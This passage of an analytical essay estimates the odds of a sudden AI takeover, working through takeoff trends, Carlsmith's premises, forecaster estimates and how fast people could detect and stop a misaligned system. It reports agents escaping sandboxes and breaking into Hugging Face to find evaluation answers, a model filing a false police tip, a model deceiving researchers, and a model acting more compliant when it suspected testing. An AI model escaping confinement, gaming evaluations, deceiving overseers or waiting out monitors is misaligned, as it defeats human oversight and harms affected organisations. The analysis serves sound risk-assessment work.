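- The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how quickly they got there, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.
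- Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to label 540 final submissions by how original they were, and none contained a newly invented component. Nor did about 1,600 experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained none either.
- When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tested fell by half or more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

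The last result is relevant to a dispute about whether AI research is easy to automate. Patel argues that it is, because progress has many measurable proxies, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. But TasteVal suggests that models do much better when someone gives them the measure, and much of real research consists of finding one.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, 51% of simulations had originally produced a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgement alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution come sooner than the last. With the new trend, 88% did, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe these results as naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The 88% is also not the share of simulations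 with a sudden jump, because a taste-only singularity can still take years, as the table above shows.

The second model comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's help with research was growing too slowly to sustain acceleration. Adding the TasteVal trend reverses that conclusion for most of their range of assumptions, provided AI directs all the experiments and no research spending goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result therefore depends on whether research is fully automated, which no developer has achieved.

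### Christiano's figures for the next year

Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, put "maybe a 1/3 chance" on superintelligence within one year "if we do not slow" in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thought it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them.

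It is tempting to divide 10% by one third and conclude that Christiano gives superintelligence about a 30% chance of taking over. That would be a mistake. The one third assumes that nobody slows down, and the 10% includes the chance that somebody does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an even chance of slowing. Suppose also that superintelligence would take over half the time if nobody slowed, and that the risk of takeover would be 3% if somebody did. Then

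P(takeover) = 0.5 × (1/3 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.03 ≈ 10%

These numbers fit both of Christiano's figures, but the chance of takeover given superintelligence and no slowing is 50%, not 30%. Many other combinations fit too, so the two figures don't determine that chance.

"More like 10% than 1%" is also a rough order of magnitude. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if we press ahead as fast as we can. The summary gives no deadline, so this figure isn't comparable with the one-year figures. None of these estimates is specifically for a scenario with a single leading system. The one-third figure is the closest to an estimate of the sudden jump, though superintelligence could arrive within a year without the last stretch taking only days or months.

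Other forecasters, including Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil, differ widely on how soon and how fast this could happen. I'd treat the one-third estimate as the high end of what a careful researcher has said publicly about the coming year. I think Forethought's 20% is more useful for judging how abrupt an explosion would be once AI research is automated.

### Would one system be in front?

Researchers have published almost no probability estimates for this step. There is some evidence about how far apart developers are today, and there are arguments about whether an intelligence explosion would widen or close the gap.

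Today's gaps look small. On 6 October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave Google's best model 68.9%, Anthropic's 67.0% and OpenAI's 63.1% on its main index. Meta followed at 58.2%, the Chinese company Xiaomi at 55.2% and SpaceXAI at 55.0%. Converting these gaps into months would require knowing how fast scores rise. The research group Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Both comparisons cover only released models. A company might keep its best system to itself during an intelligence explosion, and its real lead would then be larger than public benchmarks showed.

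A feedback loop makes a given head start a bigger advantage. At TasteVal's doubling times, a six-month head start meant a 1.3-fold lead in research efficiency before December 2025 and means a fourfold lead now. Davidson and colleagues argue that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs only algorithms and the chips a company already has. An explosion that also involved designing and manufacturing better chips would depend on suppliers across the world, so it would spread power across many countries and industries. A software explosion would also get going fastest, so a sudden jump and a single leading system are more likely to occur together than separately.

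Theft makes it less likely that one system would stay in front. Christiano thinks that AI companies' security is too weak to protect a lead, and that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Ideas also spread without theft, when staff change jobs or rivals work out a method for themselves.

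How much theft narrows the gap depends on timing. If capability doubles every month and a thief needs two months to get the stolen system running, the victim will be four times ahead by then. The thief also needs enough chips to keep improving the system. A theft late in the explosion, after growth has begun to level off, would close much more of the gap. Stolen copies still might not act as a counterweight to the original, since they would start with the same goals.

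A leading company would probably run thousands of copies of its best model, perhaps alongside several other models. A large lead for that company would put one system in front only if those copies acted together. If they didn't, the company's AIs might check one another even when no rival could.

Small gaps and poor security suggest that the lead would usually be short, and a fast software explosion is the main reason to think a short lead might be enough. This step therefore depends on how likely a single leader is given a sudden jump, which I expect to be a good deal higher than the probability of a single leader in general. I can't see how to estimate that conditional probability precisely. Anything from about one in four to three in four seems defensible to me, and no published estimate narrows the range.

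## How likely are misaligned goals and a successful seizure of power?

Researchers have published far more probability estimates for misaligned goals and the decisive move than for the single leading system. The best-known set comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. More than thirty other people then estimated probabilities for the same premises, which shows fairly precisely where they disagree.

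### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would help those plans. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, and all must hold by 2070.

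1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
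6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the future open to humanity: 95%.

The product is about 5%.

Carlsmith found the third premise especially hard to judge. He thought that building a system that behaves well in every possible situation would be very difficult, because current training rewards good behaviour without giving developers control over the system's objectives. But a developer only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Developers can limit its abilities, monitor it closely and train hard against any attempt to gain power that they observe, and Carlsmith thought this might help a lot.

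The dangerous systems must also look attractive, or nobody will deploy them. They might do so through deception, since a system that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well in tests. But Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific pattern, because the system has to care about what happens after deployment, gain enough from being deployed, and fool people who are looking for this kind of deception.

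Deception isn't necessary, though. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people, and keep them in a laboratory where they work for food and entertainment. If the chimps could design a vaccine during a pandemic, or win a politician a Senate seat, somebody would give them real influence. People might do so even knowing that the chimps would seize power if it got them more food.

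If dangerous systems are both easier to build than safe ones and tempting to use, the fourth premise becomes fairly likely, because some developers are less cautious than others and put pressure on the rest. Carlsmith leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false, because earlier, smaller failures may prompt a response, the systems' abilities or time horizons may be limited, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident. On the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of control over humanity. Still, a world that has failed to prevent that much damage may also be unable to stop it from getting worse.

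All of these numbers are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Small changes to the premises compound, so raising the first five from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the total. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, so people who still quote 5% as his view are out of date. He gave no new figures for the individual premises, so the new total doesn't show which ones he had changed his mind about.

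### Removing the premises that don't bear on takeover

Carlsmith's six premises don't require speed or a single leading system, and he doesn't assume a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion or a system that improves itself. Many AIs of similar strength could disempower humanity while competing with one another, much as humans have power over chimpanzees even though no single person rules the world. His overall probability therefore includes takeovers that last for years, so it can't serve as an estimate of the probability of a sudden takeover.

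Parts of it are still useful for the third and fifth links. A sudden jump already presupposes that powerful AI exists and that somebody wanted to build it, so premises 1 and 2 drop out. Premise 6 drops out too, because a takeover counts whether or not it is a catastrophe. That leaves

P(takeover | premises 1 and 2) = 40% × 65% × 40% = 10.4%

The first two factors multiply to 26%, which is roughly the chance that misaligned systems exist and do serious damage. The remaining factor, 40%, is the chance that they then succeed in seizing power. Neither figure corresponds exactly to a link. Premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build, which isn't quite the probability that a given system is misaligned, and premises 4 and 5 both include people's failure to stop the systems.

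### From seeking power to keeping it

Carlsmith stresses that an AI that seeks power won't necessarily get it. How much it could gain by hacking depends on the defences at the time, which may also use AI. It would have to steal, rent or buy more chips to run more copies of itself, and new chip factories cost billions. Automated factories, laboratories and weapons would be easier to take over than ones that need human workers, whom the AI would have to pay, persuade or threaten. Inventing a new weapon may require physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide.

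In an open conflict, the AI would have some unusual advantages. Its copies might coordinate better than any human organisation, and it could keep backups. Biological weapons wouldn't harm it, and threats of retaliation might not deter it if nobody knew where to aim. Humans would have advantages too, since they have built most of the world's infrastructure around their own needs.

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise covers all of these routes, including peaceful ones in which AIs gain power mainly by selling useful goods and services. The peaceful routes would probably take years. A decisive move has to rely on quicker ones, so part of the 40% doesn't apply to it. But an AI that has just jumped far beyond human ability would be more formidable than many of the systems Carlsmith had in mind, which may outperform people in only some fields.

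### Where the reviewers disagree

A dozen reviewers answered the same questions. They included Thorstad, Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Wallace and Ben Levinstein, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, mainly disputed the later steps of the argument in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021).

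In the table, "takeover if built" is the product of premises 3 to 5, so it excludes the probability that people will be able and willing to build such AI.

| Reviewer | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Takeover if built | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00015% | 0.00002% | Wants a positive argument that AI would seek power; doubts permanent disempowerment |
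| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2% | 0.4% | Expects AI later; training may easily select against power-seeking |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | Expects AI later; rivals and other AIs would keep it in check |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 21% | 2% | Expects AI much later; building it may require understanding its goals |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% | 5% | Reasons given above |
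| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 26% | 12% | Wants more weight on the balance between aligned and misaligned AIs |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 54% | 30% | Thinks the risk from having many developers gets too little weight |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% | 65% | Expects AI by about 2030 and a poor response from society |

Kokotajlo's final estimate is higher than the product of his probabilities for the premises, which is 44%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that estimating in stages gives too low an answer. Nate Soares of MIRI merged several of the premises and gave an even higher estimate, more than 77%.

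Thorstad and Kokotajlo gave almost the same probability for the first premise, 75% and 77%, but the products of their six probabilities differ by a factor of about two million. A factor of more than 140,000 comes from their disagreement over premise 3, whether powerful AIs would be hard to keep from seeking power, and premise 5, whether such AIs could permanently take power from everyone.

But Thorstad is an outlier, and the pattern is much weaker without him. Lifland's total is about 74 times Garfinkel's. Premise 3 again contributes the most, with Lifland's estimate five times higher, followed by premise 5 at 2.7 times and premise 1 at 2.2 times. No single premise explains the gap, which results from moderate disagreements multiplied across all the premises.

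Wallace's estimates show why the overall totals can mislead. He gave only a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2070, less than half of Carlsmith's figure, almost entirely because he gave a 10% chance to the first premise, that the required kind of AI will exist by then. If it does, his numbers imply a 21% chance of takeover, twice Carlsmith's.

In 2026, AI models beat human experts at choosing experiments in AI research, so a 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 is now hard to defend. A low total probability is therefore little reassurance if it depended mostly on AI being far off. Setting a reviewer's probability for the first premise to 100% corrects for this only roughly, because someone who came to expect AI sooner might also revise their other estimates.

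### Would competition keep misaligned AI in check?

Aschenbrenner gave premises 2, 3 and 4 the same probabilities as Carlsmith did, but his total was about ten times lower. This was partly because he expected advanced AI to arrive later and partly because he thought people would usually correct AIs that misbehaved. He also gave the last premise only a 50% probability.

Aschenbrenner noted that the world already contains powerful agents with objectionable goals, such as Amazon and China, which has 1.4 billion people and an enormous military. Other states, firms and institutions hold them in check, and he expected the same to be true of a misaligned AI, which would appear in a world with many other advanced AIs. Governments could also attack its hardware by stopping chip shipments at sea and destroying data centres with missiles. To take over the world, the AI would need to control or defeat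 every major military, and rival powers are unlikely to give the same system control of theirs.

Carlsmith replied in the margins of the review that competition among AIs may not help humans. If several very powerful AIs each wanted to maximise clicks on a different website, they might be so evenly matched that none could dominate the others, but humans would still lose control. In his view, the outcome depends on whether people can still compete, using the AIs and tools they control.

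He also doubted that people could simply use one AI to fight another. If nobody knows how to build safe APS systems, all of them are likely to be unsafe, and anyone who wants to use one as a guard first has to solve much the same control problem. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a rogue AI might not need a large share of the world's chips.

Carlsmith's point about competition seems right, but it mostly supports the case for a gradual loss of control. For a sudden seizure, Aschenbrenner's question about the militaries matters more, because a well-matched rival AI could block one system's decisive move, even if humans gained nothing from it in the long run. Aschenbrenner also wrote that if somebody could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like the one of 2021, "we are doomed". His 20% for the fifth premise therefore assumes that no such jump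 has left one system without serious opposition, whereas a fast takeover by definition involves a jump that has.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the argument reviewed by superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. In September 2022, twenty-one of them, ten of whom the project classed as AI experts, gave probabilities independently. The company then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

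| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

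The group's final medians are higher than Carlsmith's probabilities on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. Its direct estimate that all six hold is 1%, higher than the 0.2% product of its medians. Discussion seems to have widened the gap with Carlsmith on individual premises, though forecasters who joined later may account for part of the change.

The superforecasters' final medians for premises 3 to 5 multiply to 0.7%, about one-fourteenth of Carlsmith's 10.4%. They accepted more readily than Carlsmith did that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, but they didn't expect this to lead to disaster.

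The individual answers from 2022 show this even more clearly. Among the ten AI experts, the median was 65% for the third premise and 13.5% for the fourth. Among the other eleven superforecasters, both medians were 40%. One expert was certain that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, but gave a 0.001% chance that unsafe ones would then do a trillion dollars of damage. Those two answers are consistent if developers can be expected to test dangerous systems, confine them or refuse to deploy them. The groups are so small that the difference between experts and non-experts may be due to chance.

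The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, their answers ranged from 0.001% to 100% on the fourth premise and from 0% to 70% on the fifth. A median of 5% for the fifth premise doesn't mean that a typical superforecaster had good evidence for a number close to 5%.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to defer to their numbers alone, since their record is less well established for questions that take decades to resolve. He had also already known that many thoughtful people rated the risk lower than he did. But he granted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, because he would have become more worried if the superforecasters' numbers had been higher than his.

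He was least inclined to defer on the sixth premise, because whether permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe is partly an ethical question. That disagreement does not affect the probability of a takeover, but the low figures for premises 4 and 5 do. They are the strongest evidence among these forecasts that misaligned AI would usually fail to take control. How much weight they deserve depends on how well superforecasters' record carries over to a situation that nobody has ever faced.

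### A low estimate with the doubts elsewhere

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The publication Lawfare called that thesis unproven, and listed how hard alignment is and whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that the book leaves open. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on such questions in a review the same year. In a reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, restated the blogger's five stages in wording that both of them accepted:

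| What might prevent a takeover | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI that could decide to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all such AIs safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| If not, developers find and use better alignment methods | 70% | 30% |
| If not, people catch the AIs misbehaving, shut them down and ban them until they solve alignment | 60% | 40% |
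| If not, even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The two alignment stages together reduce the total probability elevenfold, whereas the last two stages reduce it about threefold. The blogger's 70% for ordinary training refers mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people like. Developers can apply this in many situations and directly punish any attempt to take power. The blogger also observed that existing models are mostly friendly.

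Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that uses contraception. The blogger replied that evolution never selected for *wanting* to pass on genes and had no plan for how humans should behave in new surroundings, whereas developers select for the behaviour they want and try to prepare a model for unfamiliar situations.

Harms rejected the evidence from today's models, arguing that they look friendly largely because they are too weak to do serious harm, and that some have behaved badly anyway. For example, training on human approval made one version of ChatGPT flatter its users. The blogger conceded in conversation that earlier models had seemed nice more because they did little planning or acting of their own than because they were nice.

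Harms also thinks the method has a built-in flaw. If what people like to hear differs from what is true or good for them, training on their approval teaches the model to tell them what they like, and more of the same training makes this worse. He gives the example of slaveholders, whose feedback would have taught an AI to argue for slavery. This is a good reason to doubt that human approval alone produces good values, but a weaker reason to expect an AI that aims to seize power, since a model can flatter its users without having that aim.

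He also objected to the first stage. The 10% covers the whole of the distant future and counts a global ban as one of the ways to be safe, so it can't be used to show that a ban is unnecessary.

The blogger and the superforecasters both arrive at a few per cent or less, but for nearly opposite reasons. Once powerful AI exists, the blogger puts the chance that every attempt at alignment fails at 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the chance that the AIs then take over at 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. The superforecasters put the chance that alignment is much harder at 58%, and the chance that damage and disempowerment would follow at 25% × 5%, or about 1%.

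So the two low totals don't confirm each other. Multiplying the more pessimistic factor from each gives 58% × 32%, or about 19%, while multiplying the more optimistic factors gives about 0.1%. The comparison is rough because alignment can be "much harder" and still succeed.

### Using these numbers for a sudden takeover

Most of these estimates are several years old, and newer ones do little to replace them. Growiec and Prettner's 2026 tree has a separate step for misaligned goals, but its probabilities are illustrative. Christiano's 2026 estimate of about 10% for a takeover within twelve months isn't divided into stages. Of the older figures here, only Carlsmith's total and the superforecasters' medians have a recorded revision. Carlsmith's total rose, while the superforecasters' medians for the later steps fell, so the two moved in opposite directions on those steps if they accounted for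 part of Carlsmith's increase.

The estimates also have to account for the sudden jump and the single leading system. Much of the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise comes from the variety of developers, since the least careful one can cause the trouble. If one system is far ahead, its goals matter most, and its developer might be cautious. But a jump within weeks would leave even a cautious developer little time to find and fix a problem, and methods that worked on the previous system might fail on the new one. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

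Nearly all the estimates above for misaligned goals fall between 10% and 75%, except Thorstad's. Bentham's Bulldog is near the bottom of that range, and Lifland and Kokotajlo are at the top. The blogger's 80% for the decisive move is closest to the conditional probability that a fast takeover needs, because it is conditional on people having already failed to catch the AIs and shut them down. The superforecasters' 5% already includes the chance that people respond in time, so it isn't an estimate for the decisive move alone, and multiplying it by a separate probability of a failed response would count the same safeguard twice.

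## Would people notice in time and respond effectively?

Most of the estimates so far fold people's response into the AI's chance of success. It helps to separate the two, because a response can break down at several points. To stop an AI that is trying to take over, five things have to happen in order:

1. The AI does something that gives it away.
2. A person or an automated monitor picks this up.
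3. Somebody understands what it means.
4. Somebody with enough authority decides to act.
5. The action works.

If each step has a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the response to a single sign succeeds only 17% of the time. An AI may give itself away more than once, and with three independent chances at 17% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42%. Real chances aren't independent, though, because a company that misreads one sign may well misread the next for the same reason.

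### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test of these steps took place in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were told to work in sandboxes, which are computers cut off from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were looking for the answers to OpenAI's evaluation, and nothing in the company's account suggests a plan to seize power.

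There were signs two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a file, and such notes gradually grew into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July still didn't understand what the message board meant.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test and identified the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service they were using. Security staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

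So people saw signs at least three times before the break-in, but they failed to understand them and decide to act. The July repair fixed a software fault but left in place a group of models that would look for another.

The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. It began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

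OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but had not run them on these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour during its investigation. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened in June.

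Defenders also had help from AI. Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to separate real threats from routine noise, and its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where people would usually have needed days. The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so it had to switch to an open model running on its own machines. Competent AI help is available, but defenders who haven't arranged it beforehand may lose time getting it.

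How far this carries over to a takeover attempt is uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, which found that the agents put less effort into avoiding humans than into getting past automated checks. An AI that wanted power would have more reason to avoid both. On the other hand, OpenAI found in a later test that models attacked the surrounding infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, which include safeguards.

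### Reaction times and takeoff speed

Since the incident, OpenAI has shortened several of these steps. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that let the June run continue. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

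The table compares these times, and the delays that occurred in 2026, with takeoffs of three lengths. The Hugging Face figure comes from the company's own timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

| Delay | Length | One-week takeoff | Three-month takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's order to stop, until output stops | 35 seconds | negligible | negligible | negligible |
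| OpenAI's limit for dismissing a severe alert | 30 minutes | 0.3% | negligible | negligible |
| Agents' time inside Hugging Face | 2.5 days | 36% | 3% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July, until the last known shutdown | 10 days | 1.4 times its length | 11% | 1% |
| Alert of 27 June, until the alert of 19 July | 22 days | 3 times its length | 24% | 3% |
| First internal sighting, until the alert of 19 July | about 54 days | 8 times its length | 59% | 7% |

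Suppose takeoff consists of ten evenly spaced doublings in capability. If takeoff lasted three months, an AI would become about five times as capable in 22 days, the time OpenAI lost after the June alert. If it lasted two years, the AI would become only about 20% more capable in that time, so people would still be dealing with much the same system that had set off the alarm.

Every delay that involved people working out what was going on is too long for a one-week takeoff. Only automatic shutdowns and decisions made in advance are fast enough, but these safeguards have to detect the danger without help and withstand a system far more capable than the ones their designers tested them on. Luuk's simulated barriers show how much such a safeguard can slow a very capable agent if it holds.

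The times also come from an organisation that had no reason to expect this particular failure. OpenAI would probably react faster to a second one. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Would there be a warning shot?

A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI failure that could prompt people to act. Much of the disagreement about this step is over whether a warning shot would happen and whether anyone would act on it.

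Soares expects that people would neither notice in time nor respond effectively. In his comments on Carlsmith's argument, he predicted that society would respond incompetently even to clear warnings, so people could fail at alignment even if it isn't very hard. He also thought that an AI would provide a useful warning only within a narrow range of ability, because it has to be strong enough to do serious damage but weak enough for people to recover. Kokotajlo observed that a lot of optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways a suitable one could fail to occur.

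Christiano told Patel that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. Even if a developer held back a system, weak security could let thieves steal it and carry on with it.

Aschenbrenner was far more hopeful about correcting AIs that misbehave, except if there was a sudden jump or many AIs hid their intentions together over a long period. Because of the first exception, his optimism is evidence only about slower scenarios. Another, anonymous reviewer trusted warning shots and gradual correction enough to give a probability of only 10% to Carlsmith's fourth premise, that power-seeking AI would do serious damage.

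Bentham's Bulldog gave the most explicit estimate of success, a 60% chance of a shutdown and a worldwide ban. He expected a misaligned AI to have near misses, in which it tries something plainly sinister before it is strong enough to succeed. If there is only one near miss, the five steps would have to average about a 90% probability each to reach 60% overall. The estimate is easier to defend if there are several near misses over a number of years.

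Harms doubts that people would recognise the early signs. He expects an AI's first thoughts of takeover to sound benevolent, such as a wish to extend its reach to help everyone instead of one user. The AI might even be sincere. Even if a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flags such a thought, the person who reviews it can still find it harmless.

### Is the useful band of ability narrow?

We can test Soares's claim against arithmetic and the events of 2026. Suppose that an AI becomes alarming at some level of ability and unstoppable at eight times that level, which is three doublings later. If the takeoff consists of ten evenly spaced doublings, people would have about two days between those points in a one-week takeoff, four weeks in a three-month takeoff, and seven months in a two-year takeoff. Two days would be far too short to respond, but seven months would be fairly comfortable.

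The lower edge of the band depends on whom the failure has to alarm. The Hugging Face incident did no lasting damage on a large scale, but it alarmed OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot" and paused some training of the models it planned to release next. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. If the failure only has to alarm a company that is deciding whether to stop its own work, AI has already reached the band, while still far too weak to take over.

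A worldwide ban would need a much stronger warning. Six weeks after disclosing its role in the incident, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. If governments would act only after a disaster that killed many people, the lower edge is far higher, and Soares may be right that there is little room between it and the upper edge.

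But stopping a fast takeover might not require a ban. When one system is far ahead, its developer can end the immediate danger by switching it off, as long as no copy has escaped. That decision is simpler than the one in Bentham's Bulldog's estimate, but there is much less time to make it. His 40% chance of failure therefore doesn't directly apply, and it isn't clear from the wording alone whether it is too high or too low. For a takeoff of about a week, it looks too low unless automatic safeguards handle most of the response.

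Even a wide band produces no warning if the AI waits. A system that understands it would lose has a reason to behave well until it could win. But a less capable or less patient system might reveal the danger first, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Some of those agents declined to join in after recognising that the group was attacking real systems. A sudden jump in capability would leave less time for weaker systems to fail in public, so fewer people would have learned from their failures before the capable one arrived.

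### Other evidence from 2026

In October, Anthropic reported several more cases in which its Claude models had done things they shouldn't have, in tests and in the company's own work (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). Models had exploited software flaws and worked around restrictions, and one had submitted a sensitive form. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and briefed the White House and the agencies concerned.

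Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted through a police form. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited several risky actions but did not mention submitting forms. The tip, dated 18 July, went no further than the spam category. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

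Nobody was in danger, and a dramatic failure would surely have been noticed sooner. The delay is better evidence about small signs, which can sit in a company's records for weeks because nobody has a reason to look. Once Anthropic knew, it reacted firmly by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

The clearest success is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar wrote that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,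 cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model that summer after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

With GPT-6.1 Astra, all five steps worked, and a company gave up a flagship product as a result. But that decision was about release. A fast takeover could start while the model is doing research inside the company, before anyone considers releasing it.

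Such decisions also depend on tests that show how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. According to Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was in a test, and became moderately more compliant when it suspected it was. Anthropic did not think this had kept the company from finding important problems in the model.

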